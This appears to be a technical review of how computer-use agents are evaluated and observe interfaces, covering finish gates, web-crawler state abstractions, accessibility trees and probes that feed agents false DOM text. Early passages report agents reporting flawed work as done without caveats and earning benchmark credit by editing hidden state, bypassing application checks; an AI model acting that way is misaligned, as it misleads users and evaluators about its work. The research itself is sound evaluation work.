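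Other results in the paper make task length a less convincing explanation. StateAct raised the partial score by 12.9 points on AndroidWorld and 18.8 on MobileWorld, two phone benchmarks with shorter tasks than OSWorld 2.0, where it gained 6.8 points. The near tie on OSWorld-Verified may have more to do with that benchmark. The reference harness already scored about 80% there, and Epoch AI has observed that terminal commands and Python scripts can accomplish much of what OSWorld's tasks require.

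It is also unclear what the higher score measures. Yuan and colleagues intended OSWorld 2.0 to test how well agents operate graphical software, and they note that an agent can sometimes earn credit by changing hidden state directly instead of using the interface. That may not matter to an employer who wants an expense claim filed, but a tester who wants to know whether an agent can cope with an awkward booking form learns little from a run that never opened the form. Editing stored data can also bypass the application's checks, such as one that rejects a claim without a receipt.

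### Why the finish gate passed most of the bad results

In the Artificial Analysis tests, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. The finish gate had a poor record, even though it seems well placed to correct this because it reads the saved result instead of the agent's report.

| Gate's final verdict | Fully correct tasks | Imperfect tasks |
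|---|---|---|
| Passed | 28 | 68 |
| Rejected | 1 | 8 |
| Agent never declared that it had finished | 0 | 3 |

The gate passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it, so a pass was very weak evidence that a result was correct. Of all 105 tasks that reached the gate, 27.6% were fully correct, compared with 29.2% of those it passed. A rejection was much more informative, since 8 of the 9 rejected results were imperfect.

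These are the final verdicts, so they leave out faults that agents repaired after an earlier rejection. The gate sent agents back on 28 tasks, 6 of which ended fully correct. Removing the gate lowered the binary score by 3.8 points, or about four tasks, so it seems worth having.

The gate was good at finding structural faults, such as a missing file, an unsaved edit or a result in the wrong place. The researchers' audit of all 79 imperfect tasks suggests why that wasn't enough. In 38, the agent failed mainly because it worked out a wrong value or misunderstood the instruction. Another 14 had faults that the gate could have caught but missed. A further 22 either needed something the model could not do, such as following audio or video, or had an ambiguous instruction. The researchers did not break down the last 5.

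An invented example shows how a wrong value can pass the gate. A user asks the agent to put the total of June's invoices in cell B7. One £200 invoice is dated 30 June but covers work done in July, and according to a note elsewhere in the workbook, the company counts invoices by the date of the work. The agent uses the invoice dates instead and writes a formula that gives £1,240. The gate opens the saved workbook, finds the formula in the right cell, and adds up the invoices itself. It also uses the invoice dates, so it gets £1,240 and passes the result, although the correct total is £1,040.

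In this case, the gate had complete and accurate access to the state but lacked `G`, the rule that defines which states are right. It had to construct its own version from the same instruction and documents, using the same kind of model, so it was likely to make the same mistake. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when two safeguards fail together because they share a weakness.

A second reading can still help when the agent has overlooked something. On one task, the gate rederived the status of 40 sales leads from the source documents and found that the agent had taken one status from an outdated record. The agent then found a newer email with the right status, and the corrected result passed. The paper's statement that the gate cannot judge values is a little too strong, but the 68 bad passes are a reason to limit reliance on it.

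*StateAct* concludes that reading state shifts the main difficulty from perception to reasoning. The audit covers only StateAct's own failures, so it cannot show that the difficulty shifted. Yuan and colleagues had already found that agents working from screenshots tended to forget constraints, guess instead of asking the user and skip verification, rather than struggle with basic controls.

Checking the final state also doesn't show how a run went wrong, so the StateAct researchers had to read through the run records by hand to find out. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) instead divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses models to judge whether an agent met each one. This can distinguish an agent that types the wrong thing from one that clicks in the wrong place, but developing it took more than 67,000 human annotations.

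People had settled the expected results for OSWorld 2.0's tasks in advance, so its graders could fail results that the finish gate had passed. Annotators wrote the checkpoints for each task, two other people completed it from start to finish, and several agents then attempted it to expose scoring mistakes. Hand-written checks inside an application take similar work, as do checks that also use the screen to catch visual faults. The finish gate needs no such preparation for a new task, which is its main attraction for a tester without an answer key.

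An answer key can be incomplete. Yuan and colleagues describe a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a grader that checks only the points along the way would also accept a driving route. They also wrote separate safety checks for some tasks and then found that an agent could push a project to GitLab as asked but publish a secret API key with it. The API key was in the stored files, where a grader could read it, but the grader would fail the run only if someone had written a rule against publishing it.

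## Deciding when two web pages are the same state: HTML against screenshots

A program that explores a website on its own uses a state abstraction to recognize pages it has already tested. The abstraction can compare either the pages' HTML, which the browser turns into the DOM, or screenshots of them. In June 2026, Liu and colleagues compared six abstractions in two such programs, and the only one that used screenshots came last in both. This is good evidence against that way of comparing pixels, but much weaker evidence against screenshots in general, since the study tested no other screenshot method.

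### Three kettles

A hypothetical shop sells 200 kettles, each with its own page of about 300 elements. Two of the pages differ only in price, £24 and £29. A program that treats them as different states will test the quantity box, the reviews tab and the basket button on both, and then on every other kettle's page. A third kettle is sold out, and its page has an extra four-element form for requesting an email when the kettle is back in stock. A program that treats this page as the same state as the others will skip it and never test the form.

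In *Near-Duplicate Detection in Web App Model Inference*, Yandrapally, Stocco and Mesbah (2020) define a state abstraction as a distance function `dist` and a threshold `t`. Two pages `p1` and `p2` are the same state if `dist(p1, p2) < t`. The distance might be the number of edits needed to turn one page's tree of elements into the other's, divided by the total number of elements in both trees. If the comparison ignores text, the distance between the £24 and £29 pages is 0, and the distance from either of them to the sold-out page is `4 / (300 + 304)`, or about 0.007. The researchers derived a threshold of 0.041 for this kind of distance from a random sample of page pairs. With this threshold, all three kettle pages are the same state.

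A lower threshold would catch the form, but it would also split pages for trivial reasons, since one more customer review might add four elements too. Yandrapally and colleagues found that, in real applications, no threshold could separate pairs of pages with different functions from pairs that differed only in how often some component appeared.

Near-duplicates, which are pages that differ without offering anything new to test, are common. Of 1,000 random pairs of pages classified by hand, 441 had no meaningful difference, 284 had different functions and 275 were near-duplicates. In 219 of the near-duplicate pairs, the two pages had the same template but different data.

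### Six ways to compare two pages

Crawljax, the older of the two programs in the study, compares the HTML of pages as strings by default. It therefore treats a page as a new state even if only a price has changed.

*Automatic Web Testing Using Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced WebExplor, which uses gestalt matching by default. WebExplor never merges pages with different URLs. If the URLs match, it reduces each page to a sequence of tags, such as `div` and `button`, finds the longest run that the two sequences share, and repeats the search on either side of that run. With `M` matching tags and sequences of length `a` and `b`, the similarity is `2M / (a + b)`, and WebExplor treats pages that score above 0.8 as the same state. The sold-out kettle scores 600/604, or 0.99, so this method would merge all three kettle pages if they shared a URL.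 But most shops give every product its own URL, which keeps even the £24 and £29 pages separate. Zheng and colleagues knew about such duplicates and thought they did little harm. The crawler in *SynWeaver* (2026) avoids them by comparing URL templates, and skips an element if it has already tried the one in the same position on a page from the same template.

Tree edit distance is the measure from the kettle example. Perceptual difference, or PDiff, compares two screenshots and counts the pixels that would look different to a person, allowing for the eye's sensitivity to detail, brightness and color. A new digit in a price changes very few pixels, so PDiff would correctly treat the first two kettle pages as the same state.

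WebEmbed turns each page's tags and text into a vector (a list of numbers), and a trained classifier uses the vectors to decide whether two pages are the same state. Kanaththage, Starace and colleagues (2023) give the example of a hotel site in *Neural Embeddings for Web Testing*. The list of hotels and the page for Hotel A have a similarity of 0.56, while the pages for Hotel A and Hotel B have 0.95. A classifier with a threshold of 0.8 would treat the two hotel pages as the same state and the list as a different one. Liu and colleagues used the pre-trained models from an earlier version of WebEmbed.

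Judge also uses vectors but simplifies the page first. According to its developers' *Replication Package and Evaluation Results of Judge* (2025), it merges parts of the tree that have the same structure, so a table with 20 rows and one with 21 should produce the same result. It then removes the text and attributes, and a classifier labels each pair of pages "Duplicate" or "Distinct". All four of the 2026 study's authors also worked on Judge, which is a reason for caution about any good results the study reports for it.

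### What the programs do with a state

Crawljax builds a graph of the states it has found and the actions that lead between them. On each page it tries the elements it hasn't used yet. When none are left, it goes to another state that still has some. It stops when no state has any. An abstraction that merges too many pages into one state therefore makes Crawljax stop early. Liu and colleagues restarted it whenever this happened, but restarting doesn't separate the merged pages.

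WebExplor learns which actions lead somewhere new. For every transition, meaning a state `s'`, an action `a` and the resulting state `s`, it keeps a count `N` that starts at 1 and goes up each time the transition occurs. The reward is `1/√N`. The program then updates its estimate of how useful the action is:

`Q(s', a) = 1/√N + 0.95 × max Q(s, a')`

The second term is 95% of the highest value among the actions available in the new state. It raises the value of a step that earns little reward itself, such as filling in one box of a form, because submitting the form opens a new page. If the program finds no new state for two minutes, it takes the shortest known path to the transition with the highest reward and continues from there.

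Suppose the kettle pages have a "Next product" button. If all the pages count as one state, pressing the button repeats the same transition, and the reward falls to 0.1 when `N` reaches 100. If every kettle page is its own state, each press earns the full reward of 1, which encourages the program to page through the whole catalog. The program also keeps a separate set of `Q` values for each state, so what it learns on one kettle page doesn't help on the next. With too many states, most of these sets are nearly empty and the program chooses almost at random.

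### Coverage on six applications

The study's six open-source applications include a veterinary clinic's records (Petclinic), a publishing system (Pagekit), a project board (Phoenix) and a tool for team meetings (Retroboard). Liu and colleagues ran each combination of program and abstraction five times on each application, for 30 minutes each time. They measured branch coverage, the share of the code's branches, such as the two sides of an `if`, that were executed during the run. They also applied every abstraction to the same set of pages, which Crawljax had collected in its default setup, and counted the resulting states.

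| State abstraction | Average coverage, Crawljax | Average coverage, WebExplor | States in Retroboard | States in Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 49.12% | 47.28% | 3,774 | 970 |
| Gestalt matching | 46.45% | 52.45% | 279 | 68 |
| Tree edit distance | 51.11% | 49.10% | 48 | 558 |
| PDiff (screenshots) | 39.39% | 45.73% | 274 | 210 |
| WebEmbed | 45.55% | 53.45% | 6 | 6 |
| Judge | 54.18% | 51.78% | 27 | 162 |

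Crawljax did best with Judge, which makes a fair number of states, while WebExplor did best with WebEmbed, which makes very few. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that Crawljax needs separate states to have something left to explore, whereas WebExplor needs to visit the same states repeatedly to learn from them.

The number of states is a poor guide to coverage, though. From the same Retroboard pages, string comparison produced 3,774 states and WebEmbed produced 6, yet Crawljax covered 53.80% of the code with string comparison and 55.56% with WebEmbed. It also reached 55.56% with tree edit distance, PDiff and Judge, so this was probably a limit that changing the abstraction could not raise. On Phoenix, however, Crawljax covered 34.21% of the code with WebEmbed and 72.37% with Judge. That difference accounts for about three quarters of Judge's average lead over WebEmbed in Crawljax.

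An abstraction can also be useful even if its states don't match what people would count as separate pages. Yandrapally and colleagues sorted crawled pages from Phoenix into 10 groups by function. WebEmbed's 6 states are much closer to that number than Judge's 162, although the two studies crawled the application separately. For Crawljax, then, some unnecessary splitting seems to be less harmful than a wrong merge.

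The averages depend heavily on the setup. Zheng and colleagues had tested Crawljax on the same six applications, also for 30 minutes, and reported average coverage of 20.1%, compared with 49.12% in the newer study. The automatic restarts and login scripts may explain much of this 29-point difference. It is about twice the gap between the best and worst abstractions in Crawljax, so small differences in the table are a weak basis for choosing a method.

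PDiff's last place is harder to dismiss because two teams found it, each in a test that its own method won. With Crawljax, PDiff trailed tree edit distance on five applications and tied with it on the sixth. Kanaththage and colleagues also found PDiff last in their comparison on nine applications, where their method, WebEmbed, came first.

### Why the screenshot method came last

The number of pixels that differ between two pages is a poor guide to whether the pages offer the same actions. If the kettle pages have different photographs, each 400 pixels square on a 1280×800 screen, about 16% of the screen differs, and the pages may be counted as different states although every button does the same thing. The sold-out page's extra form might take up only 2% of the screen and go unnoticed. Zheng and colleagues rejected screenshots partly because an animation can make one state look completely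 different from moment to moment. Comparing HTML has the opposite weakness, because the code can change without any effect on the screen.

PDiff's state counts suggest that it separates too many pages in some applications and merges too many in others. From Crawljax's pages, it made 565 states in Pagekit, where Judge made 71, but only 27 in Splittypie, an expense-sharing application where Judge made 123. Judge can also be wrong, but a single new threshold for PDiff is unlikely to fix both problems. A higher threshold would merge more pages in Pagekit, but also in Splittypie, where PDiff may already merge too many.

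The threshold may still have put PDiff at a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues set it at the median for near-duplicates in one of Yandrapally and colleagues' labeled datasets, so PDiff would treat about half of those near-duplicates as new states. They set the threshold for tree edit distance the same way, but this rule may suit trees better. In the 2020 random sample, the median near-duplicate pair differed in 3.8% of its pixels and had practically identical trees. Yandrapally and colleagues found that tuning thresholds to each application improved the resulting models by 34% on average.

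PDiff is also slow. Kanaththage and colleagues measured 2.03 seconds per comparison for PDiff, 0.68 for tree edit distance and 0.09 for WebEmbed. A crawler may have to compare each new page with every state it has already recorded. With 50 recorded states, checking one page would take about 100 seconds of a 30-minute run with PDiff and less than 5 seconds with WebEmbed.

Speed probably explains a good part of the result, because PDiff's judgments are not much worse than those of tree edit distance. On near-duplicates, Kanaththage and colleagues measured F1 scores of 0.65 for PDiff and 0.67 for tree edit distance (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). Yandrapally and colleagues found PDiff the most accurate of ten methods at classifying pairs of pages. In five-minute crawls, however, it processed 4 states a minute, compared with 25 for tree edit distance, and reached 30% of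 the functions that people had identified, compared with 61%. In 30-minute crawls, PDiff and another screenshot method produced better models than the HTML methods on the three applications with the most repeated components. Two of the three were Pagekit and Phoenix, where PDiff later did badly on code coverage in Crawljax.

### Learned comparison of screenshots

None of this rules out using a model trained to recognize what a screen is for. Liu and colleagues tested four HTML methods besides plain string comparison, two of them learned, but the only screenshot method they tested was PDiff, whose underlying algorithm dates from 2001. A fair comparison of HTML and screenshots would need a learned method for each.

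*ViBR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces bugs on Android phones from users' screen recordings. Before repeating an action, it has to decide whether the phone is showing the same state as the recording, even if one uses a dark theme or another language. It marks the area the user touched and uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to judge whether the current screen is functionally consistent with the recorded one. ViBR achieved 86% precision and 88% recall, better than the four existing methods in the comparison. But it compares each screen with one expected state, while a crawler needs to compare it with a growing collection, so these figures don't show how well ViBR would guide a crawler.

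Other researchers describe the rule in words. *GUITestScape* (2026) instructs a model to match a screenshot to a described state if the page type and main controls agree, ignoring exact text and scroll position. This rule would merge the £24 and £29 kettle pages, as it should for exploration. A tester checking prices would need a separate oracle, because the rule treats a page with the wrong price as the same state. Judge has the same limitation because it removes all text.

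Calling a large model for every pair of pages could be slower than PDiff. A faster method is to convert each screenshot into a vector once and compare the vectors, as WebEmbed does with HTML. *Explorer* (2025) trains a small model to give screenshots of the same state similar vectors. It needed only 284 images for one educational website. Running a model like that inside Crawljax and WebExplor, on the same six applications, would be a much better test of screenshots than PDiff was.

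FragGen, from *Fragment-Based Test Generation For Web Apps* (2021), divides a page into nested fragments and compares them using both the DOM and the screenshot. In Liu and colleagues' tests it averaged 50.43% coverage, slightly more than Crawljax in its default setup but less than Crawljax with Judge.

### The length of HTML

Liu and colleagues also built GPTWeb, a tester that explores web pages using a large language model. GPT-4o receives a screenshot of the page and describes the next element to use, and a smaller model finds that element's pixel coordinates. They chose screenshots because web pages contain too much HTML for a model to handle well.

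On the roughly thousand websites that Yandrapally and colleagues crawled, the average page had 810 elements and 105,445 characters of HTML. At about four characters per token, that is over 26,000 tokens, and an agent may need to read a new page after every click. *webMCP* (2025), which proposes a more compact alternative, puts the usual range at 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Much of the HTML is layout and decoration. In an example from *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a single text box labeled "Total Weight (kg)" took more than 100 lines. Current models accept much longer inputs than GPT-4o did, but users still pay for every token.

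The web applications used in this research have unusually small pages. The nine in Yandrapally and colleagues' set average 17,655 characters per page, and four of them reappear in the 2026 study. Tree edit distance processes the whole tree for every comparison, so it may slow down on ordinary commercial websites, whose pages are usually larger. A screenshot's size depends on its resolution, not on the amount of code behind the page.

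GPTWeb has no explicit rule for recognizing a state. It relies on a written record of its earlier steps, and like a state abstraction, a useful record leaves out most of the page. Liu and colleagues tested several kinds. With no record, average coverage was 33.47%. A list of the last five actions raised it to 40.77%, and adding a description of each resulting page raised it to 43.57%. A record of the functions tested so far, such as adding a wallet in a finance application, gave the highest coverage, 49.39%. With a full history of page descriptions, however, GPTWeb covered none of Petclinic's branches, because it kept typing into the same box and clearing it.

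### Coverage and the failures found

Higher coverage didn't reliably reveal more failures. Liu and colleagues counted distinct errors in the browser's console over all runs and applications. Crawljax found 38 with both WebEmbed and Judge, although its coverage was 45.55% with WebEmbed and 54.18% with Judge. With string comparison, it reached 49.12% coverage but found only 30. WebExplor found 33 failures with Gestalt matching, 35 with Judge and 37 with WebEmbed, at nearly equal coverage.

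These results are too few to measure a correlation, but an earlier experiment gives a reason to expect a weak one. On Splittypie, Zheng and colleagues compared WebExplor with a tool that follows a prepared model of the website. WebExplor covered less code (43.4% compared with 46.9%) but found more failures (an average of 8 compared with 4). Some failures occur only when a user does things in an order the developers didn't expect. The code for each action may already have run in the normal order, in which case the unexpected order adds nothing to coverage.

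The comparison of failures didn't include PDiff or tree edit distance, so PDiff's low coverage doesn't show that a tester using it would find fewer failures.

### What the DOM leaves out

The study measured coverage only in the code that runs in the browser. The six applications have 19,436 lines of browser code and 20,238 lines of server code. In Pagekit, about three quarters of the code is on the server, and even 100% coverage of the browser code would not have shown how much of that server code had run.

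Exploring pages runs code on the server, and testers who have the source code can measure how much. Kanaththage and colleagues measured this in five PHP applications. A better way of telling pages apart can double the amount of server code that a test runs. On Addressbook, a contacts manager, Crawljax reached 90% of the server coverage that the researchers could achieve by hand when it used tree edit distance, but only 45% when it used PDiff.

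Running the code doesn't show whether it did the right thing. The DOM gives a tester more detail about the page than a screenshot does, including controls that are out of view, but it doesn't show what the server did. To confirm that, the tester has to check the stored data, as in the example of the changed address.

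## When the accessibility tree or DOM disagrees with the screen

The DOM and the accessibility tree can also be wrong about the page itself. Suppose a developer at the kettle shop makes a Reserve button by copying the code of another button, and forgets to change a label meant for screen readers:

`<button aria-label="Add to basket">Reserve</button>`

Suppose a kettle's product page has a button with the visible text "Reserve" and the `aria-label` "Add to basket". Browsers give the `aria-label` priority over the visible text, so the accessibility tree contains a button named "Add to basket". A test that looks for a Reserve button in the tree will report that it is missing, and an agent using the tree to buy the kettle may reserve it instead.

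### How software produces the tree

The application first declares each control's role (such as button or checkbox), its name and, if it has one, its value. It can also declare the control's position, its state (such as ticked or disabled) and the actions it supports. Developers don't write most of this by hand. A standard button from HTML or a desktop toolkit already has its role and takes its name from its text. An icon has no text, so it has no name until a developer writes one.

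The operating system or browser passes these declarations to any program that asks for them. Each platform has its own API for this. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (Ramineni, Saksena and colleagues, 2026) lists UI Automation on Windows, AccessibilityService on Android and equivalents for macOS and browsers. UI Automation serves assistive technologies and test scripts, and *LUMOS* (2026) notes that it was not designed for language models.

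Neither the operating system nor the browser checks the declarations in the accessibility tree against the pixels. A tester who relies on the tree therefore depends on the developer to declare each control correctly, the toolkit to pass the declaration on, and the harness to read it at the right moment.

Some software exposes very little of its interface in the accessibility tree or DOM. A canvas is an area of a web page that a program draws itself. The browser treats it as one element, so a diagram with fifty boxes may appear in the tree as a single unnamed rectangle. In a remote desktop session, the local computer receives a picture of another computer's screen, while the interface structure stays on the other machine. The tree can also cover only part of an application. In the video editor CapCut, it includes menus and dialogs, but an agent has to work on the timeline and preview from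 screenshots.

Other content is missing from the tree only temporarily. An item in a long list may not be in the tree until the program draws it (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Hybrid Computer Use*). *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents for blind computer users, describes the same problem on websites that load content only when the user scrolls or opens a menu. A tester who counts the shop's kettles in the tree might find only 20 of the 200.

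### What a good tree allows

A screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to a working button. A good accessibility tree gives the button's role and state, and often a way to press it without the mouse. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a tool that uses this information on macOS. The agent chooses a control from a list, Tactile sends the application a request to press it, and the agent reads the tree again to check the result, such as whether a dialog has closed. If the tree has no usable entry, Tactile looks for text in the screenshot. If that also fails, the agent works from the image.

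OpenAI's Codex agent completed 41.1% of a set of Mac tasks without Tactile and 50.0% with it. The completion rate rose from 45.2% to 55.3% on tasks whose main controls had useful accessibility tree entries. It also rose on the other tasks, from 27.8% to 33.3%, so some of the gain probably came from Tactile's text recognition.

*Hybrid Computer Use*, from Microsoft Research, has a cleaner test of what the tree contributes. GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% on 361 tasks from the original OSWorld when it had code, screenshots and the tree. Removing the tree lowered the score to 62.8%. Without screenshots and the mouse, the model scored 66.1%. That difference from the full setup is within the variation between runs, but the model needed about 12% more steps.

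The screenshots were still useful when the tree was wrong. In one run, the agent typed "Square" into a field in the image editor GIMP, and the tree didn't include the new value. A screenshot showed the text, and the agent went back to using the tree. A tester with only the tree might have recorded a failed edit.

### Missing labels, slow reads and long trees

*Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how often Android developers write the descriptions that an accessibility tree needs for images and controls that show no text of their own. In AndroidControl, a 2024 collection of phone screens that researchers use to train and test agents, 57.3% of these elements had a description. For input controls, such as text fields and switches, the figure was only 27.2%, or 31.0% if the grey hint text in an empty field counts. In Rico, a collection from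 2017, the overall figure was 17.7%.

The two collections cover different sorts of apps, so the difference between their figures doesn't measure progress. The figures are also lower bounds, because some images are decorative and need no description, and a control without a description may take its name from a label beside it. Highly rated apps aren't a safer choice for a tester either. In Rico, apps rated above 4.5 had slightly worse coverage than those rated below 3.5.

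Benchmarks may make accessibility trees look better labeled than they are. In AndroidControl's recordings of people carrying out tasks, 70.0% of the tappable, textless graphics that people touched had descriptions, 9 percentage points more than those they didn't touch on the same screens. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest reporting an agent's success separately for targets with and without descriptions.

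The screen can change while the tree is being read. In a Zoom session that Liu and colleagues recorded with Tactile, each read took 0.24 to 0.85 seconds. The first snapshot had 52 elements after filtering, and later ones had hundreds. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) reports 3 to 26 seconds on OSWorld, with LibreOffice the slowest. The positions in the tree can also be wrong. *ScaleCUA* (2025) reports that some Ubuntu applications give incorrect coordinates for every element just after they start.

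Trees can also be long. In *A11y-Compressor*, Takeshita, Kawada and colleagues (2026) found that trees on OSWorld averaged 8,758 tokens, and 30,181 for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc. They removed duplicates, shortened long passages and grouped elements by screen position, which cut the average to 1,910 tokens. The open model Qwen3-VL-32B completed 20.7% of tasks with the shorter version, 15.6% with the full tree and 7.0% with screenshots alone. Newer models do far better on OSWorld, so the gain may not carry over to them.

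The full tree also put pop-up dialogs at the same level as the page behind them. On an airline's website, the agent tried to fill in the flight form while a privacy dialog covered it. The form's entry in the tree was accurate, but the agent didn't recognize that it couldn't use the form yet.

### Measuring which channel a model believes

These faults would matter less if a model that received both a tree and a screenshot could detect a conflict and use the correct source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 735 probes in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* Each probe has a real screenshot, a text description of the same interface taken from the DOM or a similar structure, and a multiple-choice question about something on the screen. The right answer is always what a person would see on the screen.

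For 230 of the probes, the researchers edited the structure but not the screenshot. For example, they changed the DOM entry for a control that reads "Reservations" on the screen to "Budget Truck". Another 225 are naturally occurring disagreements that a crawler found on 38 live websites. A further 250 concern elements that a phone's accessibility tree lists but that may not be on the screen. The last 30 are plainly visible controls, included as a check.

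In the experiment, a model answers a question from a screenshot alone, then from the screenshot with a matching interface structure, then from the same screenshot with a conflicting structure. If its answer changes between the last two, the structure must have caused the change, because nothing else was different.

Their main measure, the Perception-Fusion Gap, leaves out questions that the model gets wrong by misreading the picture. `C` is the set of probes that the model answers correctly from the screenshot alone, and `F` is the set of probes in `C` for which it gives the structure's answer once the two conflict:

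`PFG = |F| / |C|`

Here is an invented example with five probes from the kettle shop.

| On the screen | In the edited DOM | Answer from the screenshot alone | Answer from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Add to basket | Reserve | Add to basket |
| £24 | £29 | £24 | £24 |
| In stock | Sold out | In stock | Sold out |
| 2 liters | 1 liter | 2 liters | 2 liters |
| 3 reviews | 8 reviews | 8 reviews | 8 reviews |

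The model reads the first four correctly from the screenshot, so `|C|` is 4. With both channels, it switches to the DOM's answer for two of those four, so the gap is `2 / 4 = 0.50`. The reviews question doesn't count, because the model mistook the 3 for an 8 before it received the DOM. The simpler structure-following rate counts every probe where the final answer matches the DOM, which gives `3 / 5 = 0.60`.

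### Results on edited and stale pages

The first two columns of figures below come from 120 probes with edited web text. The last column gives the structure-following rate on 42 unedited probes where the DOM was out of date.

| Model | Correct from the screenshot alone | Perception-Fusion Gap | Followed the stale DOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
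| GPT-4o | 0.92 | 0.69 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.90 | 0.57 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.51 | not tested |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

Even the model with the smallest gap gave up 30% of its correct readings when the DOM contradicted them. A model might sometimes guess the right answer from the rest of the page without reading the control. To rule this out, the researchers recalculated the gap for the four open models using only the probes that each model could answer from a tight crop around the control. The gap changed by at most 0.06.

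The prompt didn't tell the models which channel to trust, which is a fair criticism of the test. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was authoritative, its gap fell from 0.51 to 0.05. But two people who received the same screenshots and structures without that instruction followed the structure only 3% of the time. The models could evidently read the screen but tended to copy the structure's text anyway. In cases where Qwen2.5-VL-7B had followed the structure, blanking out only the conflicting value there made the model give the screen's answer 63% of the time, compared with 3% when the same amount of random text was blanked out.

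Most disagreements on live websites did little harm. In 140 of the 182 that the researchers scored, a hidden label or tooltip had different wording from the visible text, and no model followed this wording more than 8% of the time. The exception was stale pages, where the crawler saved the DOM, waited while a clock, price ticker or counter changed, and then took the screenshot. InternVL3-8B gave the old value for 88% of these probes. The probes came from only 11 sites, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for InternVL3-8B was 75%.

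Any harness that reads the DOM and then takes a screenshot can produce this conflict on a page that updates itself. If the kettle page drops from "4 left" to "3 left" between those steps, the model receives both numbers, possibly without any indication of which is newer. The screenshot may also be wrong about the stock, since another customer may have bought a kettle after the page last updated. A tester can use the screenshot to check what was visible but needs to query the database to check the stock.

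Most of the models also reported seeing elements that exist only in the tree. Human annotators who rechecked the screens in Rico found that 10.6% of the tree's entries had no valid counterpart on the screen, and that 37.4% of screens had at least one such entry. When tested on 114 elements that two people agreed were absent, three of the four open models reported seeing them 75% to 99% of the time. The fourth, Qwen3-VL-30B, did so only 19% of the time, although it was among the worst on web text.

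Zhang and colleagues take this mixed record as a sign that the problem won't simply disappear with the next generation of models. The evidence for that is weak. They tested three OpenAI models in June 2026 and four open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, but none from Anthropic or Google. GPT-5.4 also had a clearly smaller gap than the older GPT-4o. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 may behave differently, but somebody would have to run the probes on them to find out.

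Ignoring the structure would also be a mistake. Blurring the relevant part of the screenshot lowered accuracy to 54% for one model and 59% for another, and a correct structure raised it to at least 95%.

### From a wrong reading to a wrong click

A wrong belief is more serious once the agent acts on it, and how often that happens depends on how the agent names its target. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B perform the same clicks on Android in four ways, with false text in the structure. The model followed the structure 11% of the time when it gave screen coordinates, 64% when it gave an element's identifier (like `ref=e14` in the changed-address example), 90% when it gave the element's number in a list and 98% when it gave the text label. However, even when the structure and screen agreed, it missed 43% of its targets using coordinates, compared with 4% using list numbers.

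Agents rarely recovered from an early mistake. In a set of short web tasks, the researchers introduced a conflict only at the first step and kept every later observation accurate. In tasks that normally took two or more steps, agents that followed the false text at the start failed at least 97% of the time.

The researchers also compared three remedies with doing nothing, using four open models on simple web tasks. The first is a prompt instructing the model to trust the screenshot. The second, the certificate check, crops the screenshot around the chosen element, asks a model whether the crop shows the right thing, and blocks the click if it doesn't. The third, the consistency gate, makes the same check, but after a failure it searches the other elements on the screen for one that matches. The ranges below cover the four models.

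| Remedy | Clicked because of false text | Failed, false text | Clicked an absent element | Failed, absent element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93–98% | 96–100% | 69–95% | 76–99% |
| Prompt | 92–97% | 95–100% | 63–95% | 73–99% |
| Certificate check | 22–38% | 96–100% | 0% | 79–99% |
| Consistency gate | 28–43% | 56–75% | 3–7% | 46–66% |

The prompt worked well when GPT-5.4 only had to answer questions, but it hardly helped here because the agent still had to pick its target from the list containing the false text. With the certificate check, the agent made far fewer wrong clicks but completed almost no extra tasks, which may be acceptable if a wrong click would send money. Only the gate reduced both wrong clicks and failures. It needed about two extra model calls per action, and between 3.3 and 5.5 on crowded Android screens, where it repaired fewer of the errors. It also uses the tree's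 coordinates to decide where to crop, so it would not help with the Ubuntu applications that report every position wrongly.

*Hybrid Computer Use* has a safeguard against stale information that uses fewer resources. Just before an agent acts on an element from the tree, the software looks the element up again and rejects the action if the element has disappeared or been replaced. Before a click by coordinates, it checks that the windows are still arranged as they were in the last screenshot. In three runs with GPT-5.4, stale information accounted for 88 errors in 10,783 calls. This safeguard doesn't compare the tree with the pixels, so it wouldn't catch the mislabeled Reserve button.

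### Mismatches in working agents

Mismatches between an agent's observations and the live interface also cause failures outside experiments. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed 335 failures in 40 open-source agents that operate graphical interfaces (*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*). In 88 of them (26.3%), the agent's tools had failed to give it evidence about the interface, or had given it evidence that was wrong, out of date or incomplete.

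Bad labels caused few of the published examples. The agent UI-TARS-desktop tried to send a WhatsApp message while its own transparent status window covered the Send button. The button was visible in the screenshot, but the window received the click and the message was never sent. Another agent gave its model the dimensions 1920×1080 for every display. A third, SeeAct, repeatedly failed to find a table column it could have reached by scrolling sideways.

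These cases suggest that using screenshots doesn't prevent the problem. Of the 40 agents, 58% used only screenshots, 15% used only structure such as the DOM, and 27% used both. Agents that relied on screenshots had a larger share of their failures in observing the interface and carrying out actions, while those that relied on structure had a larger share in planning, where they mistook a DOM snapshot for evidence of progress.

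Shao and colleagues count late feedback separately from the 88 failures and found it in 8 of the agents. In one of them, the tool reported a successful key press before the operating system had finished redrawing the window, so the next observation showed the old state.

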